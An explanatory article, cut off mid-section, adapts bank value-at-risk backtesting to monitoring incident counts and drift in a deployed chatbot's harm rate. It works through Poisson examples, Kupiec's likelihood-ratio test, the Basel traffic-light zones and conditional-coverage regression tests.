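# Backtesting Incident Exceedances: Detecting Clusters and Drift in a Deployed System's Harm Rate

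## Incident rates, safety limits and exceedance indicators

Backtesting compares past forecasts with what happened. The word comes from finance, where banks announce a loss each day that they expect to exceed only rarely, and later count how often they exceeded it. An exceedance is a period, such as a day or week, in which the outcome passes the announced level. An analyst can use a record of exceedances to check whether they came as often as the forecaster stated, and whether anyone could have predicted them from what was known beforehand.

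The same checks could apply to harm from an AI system in use. Suppose a developer or a regulator sets a limit on how much serious harm a chatbot may do. Someone then has to judge, from only a few recorded incidents, whether the chatbot is still under the limit, whether its rate of harm is slowly rising, and whether incidents cluster. How well backtests can do this depends largely on what people count and over what period.

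### What gets counted

Here, an *incident* is a harmful event that reviewers have confirmed and attributed to the deployed system under a fixed definition. The definition must stay fixed because broadening it in March, for example, would raise the March count even if the system's behavior had not changed.

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which incidents could occur, such as conversations for a chatbot or miles for a driverless car. The *harm rate* is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. If the harm rate is λ and exposure in week t is E(t), the expected count for that week is λ × E(t). The unit can be whatever is convenient. For example, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper, reports both forecast and measured misbehaviour per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one contribution to a conversation.

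Total harm and the harm rate can move in opposite directions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the example of conversational AI and self-harm, where estimated total harm is growing but estimated use is growing much faster, so harm per use is falling. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the goal was to limit total harm or the harm rate.

A *safety limit* is a fixed ceiling on the harm rate or incident count, set by a developer or regulator according to what they will tolerate. A *forecast threshold* is a level that a forecaster announces before a period begins and expects the incident count to exceed only with a stated probability.

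### Value-at-risk and the need to check it

Forecast thresholds of this kind became standard in banking under the name value-at-risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on a stated share of days. As Campbell (2005) explains in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, a one-day 1% value-at-risk of $10 million means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on 1% of days. Since 1998 American banks with large trading businesses have had to hold capital based on their own value-at-risk estimates, which Lopez, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, describes as simply forecasts. A bank that reports too low a figure sets aside too little capital, so its supervisor needs a way to check the estimates. The Basle Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, chose a simple method in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996),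 which compares each day's figure with that day's trading result and counts the "exceptions", the days on which the loss was larger. Over 200 days, an accurate 1% value-at-risk should produce about two exceptions.

Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since January 2023, banks still count exceptions over 250 trading days, and the total puts them in a green, amber or red zone. The statistical literature developed alongside the rules. Kupiec's *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (1995) proposed an early test of how often exceedances occur. Christoffersen's *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (1998) criticised most authors for checking only this average frequency, and sought to evaluate forecasts given the information available when they were made.

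### The exceedance indicator

To carry the method over to incidents, replace the day's loss with a count. Let N(t+1) be the number of incidents in week t+1, and let q(t) be the threshold that the forecaster announces at the end of week t. The *exceedance indicator* is

I(t+1) = 1 if N(t+1) > q(t), and I(t+1) = 0 otherwise.

In finance, a 1 is called a "hit" or a "violation", and its stated probability in any one period is the *coverage rate*, p. Bank supervisors often quote the complement, so their 99% coverage is p = 1% here.

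The forecaster has to fix q(t) before week t+1 starts, because a threshold adjusted after seeing part of that week's data would not be a valid test of the forecast. The forecast can use only the *information set*, which is everything the forecaster knew when making it. Campbell's version for a bank includes market conditions and the make-up of the portfolio. For a chatbot, it would include past incident counts, the model version in service, any planned launch, and an estimate of next week's traffic. The forecaster doesn't know next week's actual traffic, and so has to predict exposure as well as the harm rate. Incidents that users have reported but reviewers have not yet confirmed are included only as reports.

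Epidemiologists use almost the same method. Every week, the UK Health Security Agency runs the Flexible Farrington Algorithm, which fits a model to five years of disease counts and computes an upper threshold for the current week, with a nominal false-alarm probability of 0.5%. The algorithm flags the week if the count reaches that threshold. For Covid-19, the agency adapted it to use daily counts, a baseline of only 42 days and separate thresholds for 316 local authorities in England (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025, *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*).

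The team found that adjusting for exposure can mislead. They first adjusted case counts for the number of people tested. When schoolchildren began regular testing with rapid kits in March 2021, the number of tests jumped and the share of positive results dropped. About a week later, testing fell back, the share rose again, and more authorities were rated red. Because these swings came from changes in testing volume, the team dropped the adjustment and modelled case numbers alone.

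A chatbot's exposure measure could mislead in the same way. If a new product adds ten million trivial conversations a week, such as requests to set timers, incidents per conversation will fall even though nobody is safer. Dividing by exposure helps only while a unit of exposure means roughly the same thing over time.

### A chatbot with two incidents a week

One example will serve for most of the calculations. A chatbot handles a million conversations a week, and each has a two-in-a-million chance of ending in an incident, independently of the others. That gives two incidents a week on average. With so many independent chances, each of them tiny, the weekly count very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. If the mean is μ, the probability of exactly k incidents is

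P(N = k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

The forecaster announces a threshold of 4 every week, so an exceedance is a week with five or more incidents. With μ = 2, the probability of four or fewer incidents is e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3), which is 7e^(−2), or 94.73%. The coverage rate is the remaining 5.27%, about one week in nineteen.

Now leave the threshold at 4 and let the true mean be higher than the forecaster thinks.

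| True mean, incidents per week | Probability of five or more | Expected exceedances in 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.27% | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 9.6% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 18.5% | 9.6 |
| 4 | 37.1% | 19.3 |

Exceedances grow faster than incidents. A 20% rise in the mean number of weekly incidents, from 2 to 2.4, nearly doubles exceedances, and doubling the mean multiplies them by seven. The mean could rise to 2.4 because the chatbot has become 20% more harmful per conversation, or because an unchanged chatbot now has 1.2 million conversations a week instead of one million. In the second case, the forecaster underestimated traffic.

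### False alarms and power

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the analyst holds to until the data make it hard to believe. Here the claim might be that the true coverage rate is 5.27%, as announced. The test is a rule for when to reject the claim. A *false alarm* occurs when the rule rejects a true claim. *Power* is the probability that the rule rejects the claim when the forecast or the system is faulty. It depends on how bad the fault is and how much data there is.

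The crudest rule looks at one week and rejects if it has five or more incidents. Its false-alarm probability is 5.27%, and the rest of the table's middle column gives its power, which is poor. Even if the mean has doubled to 4, the rule misses the change 63% of the time.

The same rule fails in a different way over a longer period. Over 52 weeks, an accurate forecast has a 94% chance of at least one exceedance, so an analyst who rejects at the first one will reject nearly every accurate forecast within the year. The Basle Committee gives the equivalent figure for banks, where rejecting a model after a single exception in 250 days would reject 91.9% of accurate models. Raising the threshold to seven exceptions reduces false alarms to about 1.4%, but a model whose true exception rate is 3% of days, three times the intended rate, would then be accepted 37.5% of the time. The committee accepted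 that no threshold would catch all the bad models without also rejecting many good ones.

An exceedance therefore does not in itself show that the forecasts are wrong. If a forecaster with a 5.27% coverage rate went several years without one, the thresholds would probably be too high.

### Whole weeks and single conversations

The indicator I(t+1) describes a whole week. A second indicator, J(i), describes a single conversation and equals 1 if conversation i led to an incident and 0 otherwise. The sum of J(i) over the week is the count N, and comparing N with the threshold gives I(t+1).

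I and J are easy to confuse because both are strings of zeros and ones. The long-run average of J is the harm rate, two in a million in the example, and it involves no threshold or forecast. The long-run average of I is the coverage rate, which the forecaster largely chooses. So "5% exceedances" means that one week in twenty was unusually bad for that forecast. One can infer almost nothing from that figure about the share of conversations that went wrong without also knowing the threshold and the traffic.

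Published work on language models mostly uses single-event indicators. For example, OpenAI's alignment blog describes a study that took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and had each of five models write a new final reply. One of the five, GPT-5 Thinking, then graded the replies against 19 categories of misbehaviour. Each grade is a J(i), and the average over many replies is a rate. This works when a person or model checks every sampled reply. Serious incidents usually surface through complaints or news stories, in which case a J(i) of 0 may only mean that nobody reported anything.

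Treating the weekly count as Poisson also assumes that individual conversations go wrong independently. A faulty update that misleads forty users in one afternoon violates this assumption.

### What a 0 or a 1 leaves out

Turning a count into an indicator discards information. Weeks with five and fifty incidents both become 1, and weeks with none and four both become 0. If four consecutive weeks have four incidents each, the indicator is 0 every week, even though the total is sixteen and the forecaster expected eight. A Poisson count with mean 8 reaches sixteen less than 1% of the time.

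The loss also appears over a full year. If the mean rises from 2 to 2.4, the expected yearly total rises from 104 incidents to about 125, a shift of 2.0 standard deviations (the usual size of chance variation). Expected exceedances rise from 2.7 to 5.0, a shift of only 1.4 standard deviations. An analyst who has the counts should therefore use them to check whether the harm rate has gone up.

Campbell argues that indicators are useful because testing them doesn't require a model of how losses behave. Lopez's scoring method, one alternative that Campbell discusses, gives each exceedance a penalty that grows with its size. The tester needs a model of losses to judge whether the total penalty is too large, so a bad result could mean that either the forecast or the model is wrong. Indicators avoid this problem because, if the thresholds are right, they are independent and each equals 1 with probability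 p, whatever the losses look like.

Incident counts offer only part of this advantage because they are whole numbers. A trading loss can take practically any value, so a bank can in principle find the threshold that it will exceed with probability exactly 1%. With a mean of two incidents a week, no threshold gives a coverage rate of exactly 5%. A threshold of 3 gives 14.3%, 4 gives 5.27%, and 5 gives 1.66%, with no possible rates in between.

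*Analysis and Forecasting of Risk in Count Processes* (Homburg, Weiß and colleagues, 2021), which applies value-at-risk to counts, deals with this by setting the threshold at the smallest whole number that the count stays at or below with probability at least 95%. The count then exceeds the threshold in *at most* 5% of cases. For the chatbot, this rule gives a threshold of 5, because the probability of 4 or fewer incidents is only 94.73%, and the true coverage rate drops to 1.66%. A tester who assumed 5% would see a third of the expected exceedances and might wrongly call the forecaster overcautious. The threshold can also change abruptly when the mean changes slightly. If traffic fell by 5%, bringing the mean to 1.9, the threshold would drop to 4 and the coverage rate would rise to 4.4%. The paper also computes an interpolated threshold that need not be a whole number. This is easier to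 estimate but changes little when counting exceedances, since any whole number above 5 is also above 5.5.

A practical fix is for the forecaster to publish the actual coverage rate next to each threshold and for the tester to use that rate. In the chatbot example, the threshold stays at 4 and the announced rate is 5.27%.

But the actual rate is calculated from a probability model, so it depends on some of the assumptions that indicators were supposed to avoid. Homburg and colleagues give an example using a century of storm surges on the German island of Norderney. The mean is 1.91 a season, close to the chatbot's two, but the variance is about 1.7 times the mean, whereas in a Poisson distribution the two are equal. They therefore fit a negative binomial distribution, which allows for the extra spread, and get a threshold of 5. A forecaster who assumed Poisson counts with the same mean would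 have picked 4 and announced a coverage rate of 4.5%. Under the fitted distribution, more than four surges occur in about 9% of seasons, so the forecaster would see about twice as many exceedances as announced, despite having the correct mean.

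## Unconditional coverage: are exceedances too frequent?

The chatbot's forecaster has a coverage rate of 5.27%, which implies about 2.7 exceedances in 52 weeks. If six or seven occur, an analyst has to decide whether that is bad luck or a sign that the announced rate is too low. This is a test of *unconditional coverage*, the claim that exceedances occur with frequency p on average over the whole period. Bank supervisors still rely mainly on this kind of test, largely because it requires only a count of exceedances.

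### Deriving Kupiec's ratio

Let n be the number of periods, x the number of exceedances and π the true probability of an exceedance. The null hypothesis is π = p. If the weeks are independent, each exceedance contributes a factor π and each other week a factor 1 − π, so a given record of ones and zeros has probability

L(π) = π^x × (1 − π)^(n−x)

Statisticians call L the *likelihood* when they hold the record fixed and vary π. The binomial formula for the probability of x exceedances in any order also includes the number of ways to place them among n weeks. That number is the same for every π, so it cancels in what follows.

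*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets out the remaining steps. The value of π that makes the record most probable is the observed share, π̂ = x/n. (To check this, set the derivative of ln L, which is x/π − (n−x)/(1−π), to zero.) Kupiec compares the likelihood at the announced rate with the likelihood at the observed share:

LR = −2 ln [L(p) / L(π̂)] = 2 × [x ln(π̂/p) + (n−x) ln((1−π̂)/(1−p))]

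LR is zero when the observed share equals p and grows as the share moves away from p in either direction. If the null hypothesis is true and n is large, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The usual rule therefore rejects the null hypothesis when LR is above 3.84.

Six exceedances in 52 weeks give an observed share of 11.5%. The first term in the bracket is 6 × ln(0.1154/0.0527), or 4.71, and the second is 46 × ln(0.8846/0.9473), or −3.15. They sum to 1.56, which doubles to LR = 3.11. The record is about 4.7 times as probable under an 11.5% rate as under the announced one, which is not enough to reject the announced rate. Seven exceedances would be enough to reject it, with LR = 5.00.

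### The exact binomial test and the z statistic

The 3.84 cut-off comes from a large-sample approximation, but only 2.7 exceedances are expected in a year. The exact binomial test avoids the approximation. If the announced rate is right, the number of exceedances follows a binomial distribution with n = 52 and p = 5.27%, so the analyst can add up the probabilities of getting x or more.

A third option is to measure the excess in standard deviations:

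z = (x − np) / √(np(1−p))

For the chatbot, the standard deviation in the denominator of z is 1.61. The analyst compares z with a standard normal distribution and, in a two-sided test, rejects the null hypothesis when z is below -1.96 or above 1.96.

| Exceedances in 52 weeks | Kupiec's ratio | z | Exact probability of this many or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.63 | −1.70 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.52 | −1.08 | 94.0% |
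| 3 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 52.0% |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 13.8% |
| 6 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 5.5% |
| 7 | 5.00 | 2.65 | 1.9% |

The two tests give different results at six exceedances, where only the z-test rejects, and at zero, where only Kupiec's likelihood-ratio test rejects. Both rely on large-sample approximations, and the binomial distribution is too skewed here for either to be accurate.

These calculations assume one coverage rate for the whole year. The analyst should replace np with the sum of the weekly rates if the forecaster publishes a different rate each week because traffic changes and thresholds must be whole numbers. Half a year at 5.27% and half at 1.66% would give 1.8 expected exceedances, compared with 2.7 for a full year at 5.27%.

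### A year with no exceedances

When a record has no exceedances, its likelihood at π̂ = 0 is 1, so Kupiec's ratio reduces to −2n ln(1−p). MathWorks uses this value in its MATLAB version of the test. Campbell instead treats the ratio as undefined, because the formula then contains the logarithm of zero, and suggests a test that is defined in this case, such as z.

Campbell also calls z the "Wald" variant of Kupiec's test. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, call z the score test and use "Wald" for a version that replaces p in the denominator with the observed share π̂. An analyst choosing software should know which version it computes, because the one with π̂ divides by zero when there are no exceedances.

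For the chatbot, a year with no exceedances gives a ratio of 5.63, so Kupiec's test rejects the forecast as too cautious. Yet such a year has a 6.0% chance of occurring when the forecast is accurate. The test also rejects when there are seven or more exceedances, which has a 1.9% chance, so it rejects accurate forecasts 7.9% of the time, although its nominal false-alarm rate is 5%. Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, warned that the chi-squared cut-off could be wrong in finite samples and worked out the distribution by simulation instead. Banks have the same problem. For them, 250 days without an exception give a ratio of 5.03, and a bank with an accurate 1% value-at-risk has an 8.1% chance of such a year.

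### One-sided and two-sided tests

A two-sided test checks whether the exceedance rate is too high or too low. A bank may care about both, since a model that overstates risk ties up capital. Someone checking for excess harm can use a one-sided test, which rejects only when there are too many exceedances and so can apply the entire permitted false-alarm rate to that side.

Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2014), in *A New Set of Improved Value-at-Risk Backtests*, object that Kupiec's test provides no one-sided critical values, and their simulations show significantly higher power for one-sided tests. A simple workaround is to reject only if the observed share is above p and the ratio is above 2.71, which gives a nominal one-sided rate of 5%, again by the chi-squared approximation. Six exceedances are enough to reject under this rule but fall just short under the exact one-sided test, at 5.5%.

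So whether six exceedances are too many depends on the test, and an analyst who chooses the test after seeing the count can get either answer. The analyst should therefore choose it before the year begins. The exact binomial test is the better default because it is easy to calculate and involves no approximation beyond the assumptions of independence and a known p.

The test can't have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. In the chatbot example, rejecting at six or more exceedances gives 5.5%, and rejecting at seven or more gives 1.9%. Ziggel and colleagues solve this by adding a tiny random number to the count to break ties. Their method would always reject at seven or more and would reject at six about 87% of the time, which makes the rate exactly 5%. But two analysts with the same record could then reach opposite verdicts because they drew different random numbers, which would be hard to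 defend to a developer who had failed the test.

### How often seven exceedances would reveal a higher harm rate

The table gives the power of the exact rule, which rejects at seven or more exceedances in 52 weeks, when the forecaster still assumes a mean of two incidents a week.

| True mean, incidents per week | Chance of an exceedance each week | Chance of seven or more in 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
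| 2 (forecast correct) | 5.27% | 1.9% |
| 2.4 | 9.6% | 22.8% |
| 3 | 18.5% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 37.1% | above 99.9% |

The rule would almost certainly detect a doubling and usually detect a 50% rise. It would miss a 20% rise more than three-quarters of the time, even after a full year and about 21 extra incidents.

This test is weak partly because it reduces counts to exceedances. A test on the year's total that rejects at 127 or more incidents, when 104 are expected, would have a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%. It would detect the 20% rise about 43% of the time, nearly double the power of the exceedance test on the same data.

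Campbell reports Kupiec's power figures for banks. If a bank's true exceedance rate is 3% instead of the promised 1%, Kupiec's test has a 65% chance of detecting the difference with one year of daily data and roughly a 90% chance with two. Campbell gives the one-year cut-off as eight exceedances, but the 65% fits a cut-off of seven. With 255 days and a true rate of 3%, the exact binomial probability is 64.5% for seven or more exceedances and 50% for eight or more.

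These figures are poor for such a large fault. Campbell calculates that a bank that reports its 3% value-at-risk as its 1% figure holds 20% too little capital if losses are normally distributed, and the shortfall is larger if losses are more extreme. The chatbot's exceedance rate would triple from 5.27% if the mean rose from 2 to about 2.8 incidents a week. Waiting two years improves the odds of detection, but the analyst then gets a result half as often, and the harm continues in the meantime.

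### The Basel traffic light

Bank supervisors based a capital rule on the one-sided binomial test. A bank's yearly count of exceptions determines its colour zone and a multiplier on its capital requirement. Under the Basle Committee's 1996 rules, a bank had to hold capital equal to the larger of its latest ten-day value-at-risk and the multiplier times its average value-at-risk over the previous 60 days, plus a charge for credit risk.

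The 1996 framework is no longer in force. The Basel Committee's current text keeps the same boundaries, calls the middle zone amber and uses lower multipliers.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow / amber | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow / amber | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow / amber | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow / amber | 3.75 | 1.88 |
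| 9 | Yellow / amber | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The increases are meant to correct the forecast. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that a bank's supposed 1% threshold is really a 2% threshold. If losses are normally distributed, the true 1% threshold is about 1.13 times as high, so the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 1.70. When setting the other increases, the committee also considered that real losses are more extreme than a normal distribution predicts.

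As Kratz and colleagues describe, the reformed rules also switched the basis for capital to expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, but the backtest still counts exceptions to the 1% value-at-risk. The multiplier therefore scales one risk measure according to how often losses exceed another.

In the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, amber starts at the smallest number of exceptions for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer, and red starts where that chance reaches 99.99%. An accurate model lands in amber or red 10.8% of the time, rather than at most 5%, because the 95.88% chance of five or fewer exceptions includes five, which is already amber. A model with a true exception rate of 3% lands in green 12.8% of the time, amber 65.1% and red 22.1%.

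The three zones let the supervisor respond in proportion to the evidence, though they don't make the count more informative. Under the committee's 1996 rules, a bank in the yellow zone had to show that its model was sound to avoid an increase in its multiplier. In the red zone, the increase was automatic except in extraordinary circumstances. Under the current text, the supervisor will raise the multiplier or may withdraw permission to use the model.

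Under the guidance, supervisors are to recalculate the boundaries for other sample sizes. With the same two percentages and the chatbot's 52 weeks and 5.27% coverage rate, amber would start at six exceedances and red at ten. If the true mean were 3, the chatbot would finish the year in red 50% of the time, in amber 44% and in green 6%. If it were 2.4, the chatbot would finish in green 62% of the time and in red 2%.

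Two details of the current rules would be worth copying for incidents. If a bank can't produce its value-at-risk or its trading result for a day, that day counts as an exception. A similar rule for a chatbot would count a week as an exceedance if the developer had not finished reviewing its reports, so that nobody could improve the record by leaving a bad week unreviewed. The Basel Committee also requires tests for each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 1% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 2.5% level, loses the right to use its own model for capital. These limits are loose, since a desk with an accurate model would average only 2.5 exceptions a year at the 1% level and 6.25 at the 2.5% level. A developer could likewise test products separately, since a bad record in one can be hidden in the total.

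### Order, timing and size

Kupiec's ratio, z, the exact test and the traffic light all depend only on the number of exceedances, x, so rearranging the exceedances within the year changes none of them.

Campbell contrasts a bank with four exceptions in a row and a bank with eight spread out evenly. The four in a row may be the stronger sign of bad risk management, and a run of unexpected losses may put a bank under more stress than a larger number with time to recover between them. Yet the traffic light raises the multiplier only for the bank with eight. (Campbell's text spreads the eight over two years, but they would leave the green zone only if more than four fell within one.)

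For the chatbot, six exceedances in consecutive weeks produce the same ratio of 3.11 as six spaced two months apart, and Kupiec's test rejects neither. If weeks were independent and the coverage rate were right, the chance of six in a row somewhere in the year would be about one in a million. An analyst needs a test that accounts for the order of exceedances to detect such a run.

Clustering can also cause a false rejection. Suppose exceedances always came in pairs, so that each fortnight had a 5.27% chance of two exceedances and otherwise had none. The average rate would match the announced rate, but seven or more exceedances would occur in 4.5% of years, compared with 1.9% under independence. A rejection might then result from the pairing rather than from a wrong average rate. The Basle Committee made a similar allowance in 1996, noting that ten exceptions caused by one abrupt market change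 might call for a different response from ten separate failures.

The total doesn't distinguish old weeks from recent ones. If the chatbot's mean were 2 for nine months and 4 for the last three, the expected number of exceedances would be 6.9, just short of the number needed to reject. The same total could come from a chatbot that the developer fixed after a bad spring. Under the 1996 framework, banks counted their exceptions every quarter, using the latest twelve months. Quarterly counting detects a problem sooner, but repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm.

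The count also ignores the size of each exceedance. The Basle Committee told supervisors to use their judgement and worry more about losses far above the forecast. Kratz and colleagues instead propose a statistical test that sets several thresholds and checks how many outcomes fall between each pair. In their simulations, tests with four or more thresholds were much better than the ordinary exception count at detecting faulty loss models. For the chatbot, an analyst could count weeks with five or six incidents separately from weeks with seven or more. If the weekly mean rises from 2 to 3, weeks with five or more incidents become 3.5 times as common, and weeks with seven or more become 7.4 times as common. But even at a mean of 3, weeks with seven or more would occur less than twice a year on average.

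## Conditional coverage: can exceedances be predicted from what was known?

A forecast can have the right exceedance rate over a year but the wrong one in every week. Suppose the chatbot's developer is comparing two versions of its model and tosses a coin every Friday to decide which version will serve all users the following week. One version causes an average of one incident a week and the other causes three. The forecaster ignores the coin and always announces a threshold of 4. Five or more incidents occur in 0.4% of weeks with the safer version and 18.5% of weeks with the other, so the forecaster announces the average, 9.4%, as the probability of exceeding the threshold.

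In the long run exceedances will occur at exactly that rate, so the announced rate will pass a test of unconditional coverage. But anyone who sees how the coin lands will know whether the announced rate is about 26 times the true rate or only half of it.

Christoffersen designed his 1998 framework to cover faults of this kind. *Testing interval forecasts* (Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour, 2011) explains that the framework adds two hypotheses, independence and conditional coverage, to unconditional coverage. Independence means that past exceedances give no information about later ones. Conditional coverage implies both independence and unconditional coverage.

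### The exact requirement

Write Ω(t) for the information set at the end of week t. Conditional coverage requires that

P(I(t+1) = 1 | Ω(t)) = p for every t,

where the vertical bar means "given". Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2007), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, put the practical meaning this way: nothing the forecaster knew at the time should help to predict an exceedance, because anything that did help should have gone into a better threshold.

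The indicator is always 0 or 1, so its expected value equals the probability of a 1. The requirement is therefore the same as

E[I(t+1) − p | Ω(t)] = 0.

Statisticians call a sequence with this property a *martingale difference*. Suppose a ticket costs p dollars and pays one dollar if next week brings an exceedance. Under conditional coverage, this price is fair every week, so a gambler who knows everything in Ω(t) can't make money on average by choosing when to buy. But in the coin example, where the ticket costs 9.4 cents, a gambler who buys only before weeks with the worse version makes an average profit of 9 cents a ticket.

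Tests rely on one consequence. Let Z(t) be any variable known at the end of week t. Given Ω(t), Z(t) is just a fixed number, so multiplying it by I(t+1) − p still gives an expected value of zero. Averaging over all weeks,

E[(I(t+1) − p) × Z(t)] = 0.

So the exceedances must be uncorrelated with every known variable. If the forecaster announces a different coverage rate each week, the same argument holds with p(t) in place of p.

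### Why the exceedances must be independent

The information set at the end of week t includes the indicators I(1) to I(t). If the probability of an exceedance the next week is p whatever the full set contains, it is also p given any record of past exceedances alone, because that probability is an average of values that all equal p.

The probability of exceedances in both of the first two weeks is then P(I(1) = 1) × P(I(2) = 1 | I(1) = 1), which is p × p. Each further week multiplies the result by p if it has an exceedance and by 1 − p if it doesn't. Any given record with x exceedances in n weeks therefore has probability p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x), whatever their order. This means the weekly indicators are independent Bernoulli variables, each equal to 1 with probability p. The record's probability is also the likelihood L(p) in Kupiec's ratio, so conditional coverage implies the independence that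 Kupiec's test assumes.

The reverse argument works only if the information set contains nothing except past indicators. In that case, as Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour note, conditional coverage and independent Bernoulli exceedances are equivalent. In the coin example, the tosses are independent, so the weekly exceedances form an independent Bernoulli sequence with probability 9.4%. Knowing every past exceedance doesn't help to predict the next one, but knowing the model version does. No test that uses only the string of zeros and ones, including the tests of runs and gaps for clustering, can detect the fault, however long the string is.

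For outcomes that vary continuously, such as trading losses, Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that the exceedance indicator has the right frequency and is independent of the whole information set if and only if the threshold is the true conditional quantile. That quantile is the level the outcome will pass with the stated probability given everything known, so there is only one correct threshold. Incident counts can have more than one. With a mean of two, a threshold of 4 announced at 5.27% and a threshold of 5 announced at 1.66% both satisfy conditional coverage.

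### A forecaster who picks thresholds at random

Engle and Manganelli (2004), in *CAViaR*, give an extreme example of exceedances that are independent but that anyone could predict. Their example uses investment returns, where a hit is a return below the threshold, so high and low are reversed for incident counts.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the chatbot can achieve a coverage rate of 5% by picking thresholds at random. Every week, a random number generator picks a threshold of 1,000 with probability 95% and −1 with probability 5%. The chatbot never has more than 1,000 incidents in a week and always has more than −1, so an exceedance occurs exactly when the generator picks −1. The long-run frequency is exactly 5%, and the exceedances are independent because the random numbers are. Banning negative thresholds would not prevent this, because the count is above 0 in 86.5% of weeks,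 so picking a threshold of 0 in 5.8% of weeks also gives 5%.

But the threshold is part of the information set, so anyone who reads the announcement knows whether an exceedance is coming. The probability of an exceedance is 0 after a threshold of 1,000 and 1 after a threshold of −1, so it is never 5%.

Nobody is likely to submit such a forecast, but Engle and Manganelli treat it as the limiting case of an ordinary problem, error in estimating the threshold. Suppose that the chatbot's true mean is always 2, but the forecaster's estimate varies at random, so that the threshold is 3 in two weeks out of seven and 5 in the rest. Every week the forecaster gives the probability of an exceedance as 5.27%. The average exceedance rate matches this forecast, because the weeks with too low a threshold balance the weeks with too high a one. Yet the probability of an exceedance is 14.3% when the threshold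 is 3 and 1.7% when it is 5. This fault would be hard to detect, because in a year an analyst would expect only about two exceedances in the 15 weeks with the low threshold and fewer than one in the other 37.

Holzmann and Eulert describe a forecaster who removes chance by repeatedly issuing 99 extremely high thresholds and then one extremely low one. The observed frequency settles at 1% much faster than it would for an honest forecaster. With a long record, an analyst could detect this strategy from the exceedance indicators alone, because the exceedances are evenly spaced.

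Publishing the actual coverage rate beside each threshold solves the problem of whole-number counts but opens another loophole. A forecaster can announce a threshold of −1 with a rate of 100% and a threshold of 1,000 with a rate of 0%. Every announcement is true and conditional coverage holds, but the forecast is worthless. Whoever commissions the forecast should therefore also restrict the rates, for example by asking for the smallest threshold with a rate of at most 6%.

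### The Engle–Manganelli regression test

Since no known variable may be correlated with the exceedances, an analyst can try to predict them and see whether it works. Define Hit(t+1) = I(t+1) − p, which is 1 − p in a week with an exceedance and −p in any other week. The usual form of Engle and Manganelli's *dynamic quantile* test fits this equation by least squares:

Hit(t+1) = β0 + β1 Hit(t) + β2 Hit(t−1) + β3 Hit(t−2) + β4 Hit(t−3) + β5 q(t) + error

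Here q(t) is the threshold announced for week t+1. The analyst can add other known variables, each with its own coefficient. Under conditional coverage every coefficient is zero, including the intercept β0, which would otherwise pick up a wrong average frequency. The test statistic is

DQ = (sum of the squared fitted values) / (p(1−p)).

If nothing predicts the hits, the fitted values are close to zero. When the forecast is sound, the divisor is the variance of a single hit, and in large samples DQ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coefficient. With the six coefficients above, the 5% cut-off is 12.59.

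Small versions of the test show how it works. With only an intercept, every fitted value is x/n − p, and DQ is the square of the z statistic for unconditional coverage. Now add a variable that is 1 in weeks with a new model version and 0 in weeks with the old one. DQ becomes the sum of two squared z statistics, one for each group of weeks, and the cut-off is 5.99. Suppose that the chatbot has six exceedances in a year, with each version in service for 26 weeks. If three fall under each version, DQ is 4.1 and the forecast passes. If all six fall under the new version, DQ is 18.0 and the forecast fails. (An exact calculation agrees: an accurate forecast has only a 0.2% chance of six or more exceedances in 26 given weeks.)

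The random-threshold forecaster fails the DQ test badly. When the threshold is the only variable besides the intercept, the regression predicts every hit perfectly. A year with three low thresholds gives a DQ of 59.6 and a year with one gives 21.7, both far above the same cut-off of 5.99. The forecaster passes only if the generator never produces the low threshold, which happens in 7% of years.

Engle and Manganelli tried the test on daily prices for General Motors, IBM and the S&P 500 share index, fitting several models to 2,892 days and testing them on the next 500. One model of the S&P 500's 5% value-at-risk had 28 exceedances when 25 were expected, which is well within chance, but the test rejected it with a p-value of 0.0005. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the forecast is sound. They think the model probably failed because the index became much more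 volatile near the end of the sample. Another of their models had exactly 25 exceedances for General Motors and passed with a p-value of 0.92.

The test uses only the announced thresholds and the outcomes, so an outside auditor can run it without seeing the forecaster's model. Engle and Manganelli suggested it to bank regulators for that reason.

### Least squares, logit and few exceedances

A straight line is an awkward model of a variable with only two values. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Pham, 2012) points out that its fitted probabilities can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that the variance of the error changes with the fitted probability. The second problem disappears when the null hypothesis is true, because every week then has the same probability and so the same variance. Least squares can therefore give a valid test in large samples, even though it describes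 a faulty forecast poorly. If the announced rates differ from week to week, the analyst should divide each week's hit and explanatory variables, including the constant, by √(p(t)(1−p(t))).

The alternative is a *logit* regression, which keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 by modelling the log of the odds:

ln[P / (1−P)] = a + b1 Z1 + b2 Z2 + …

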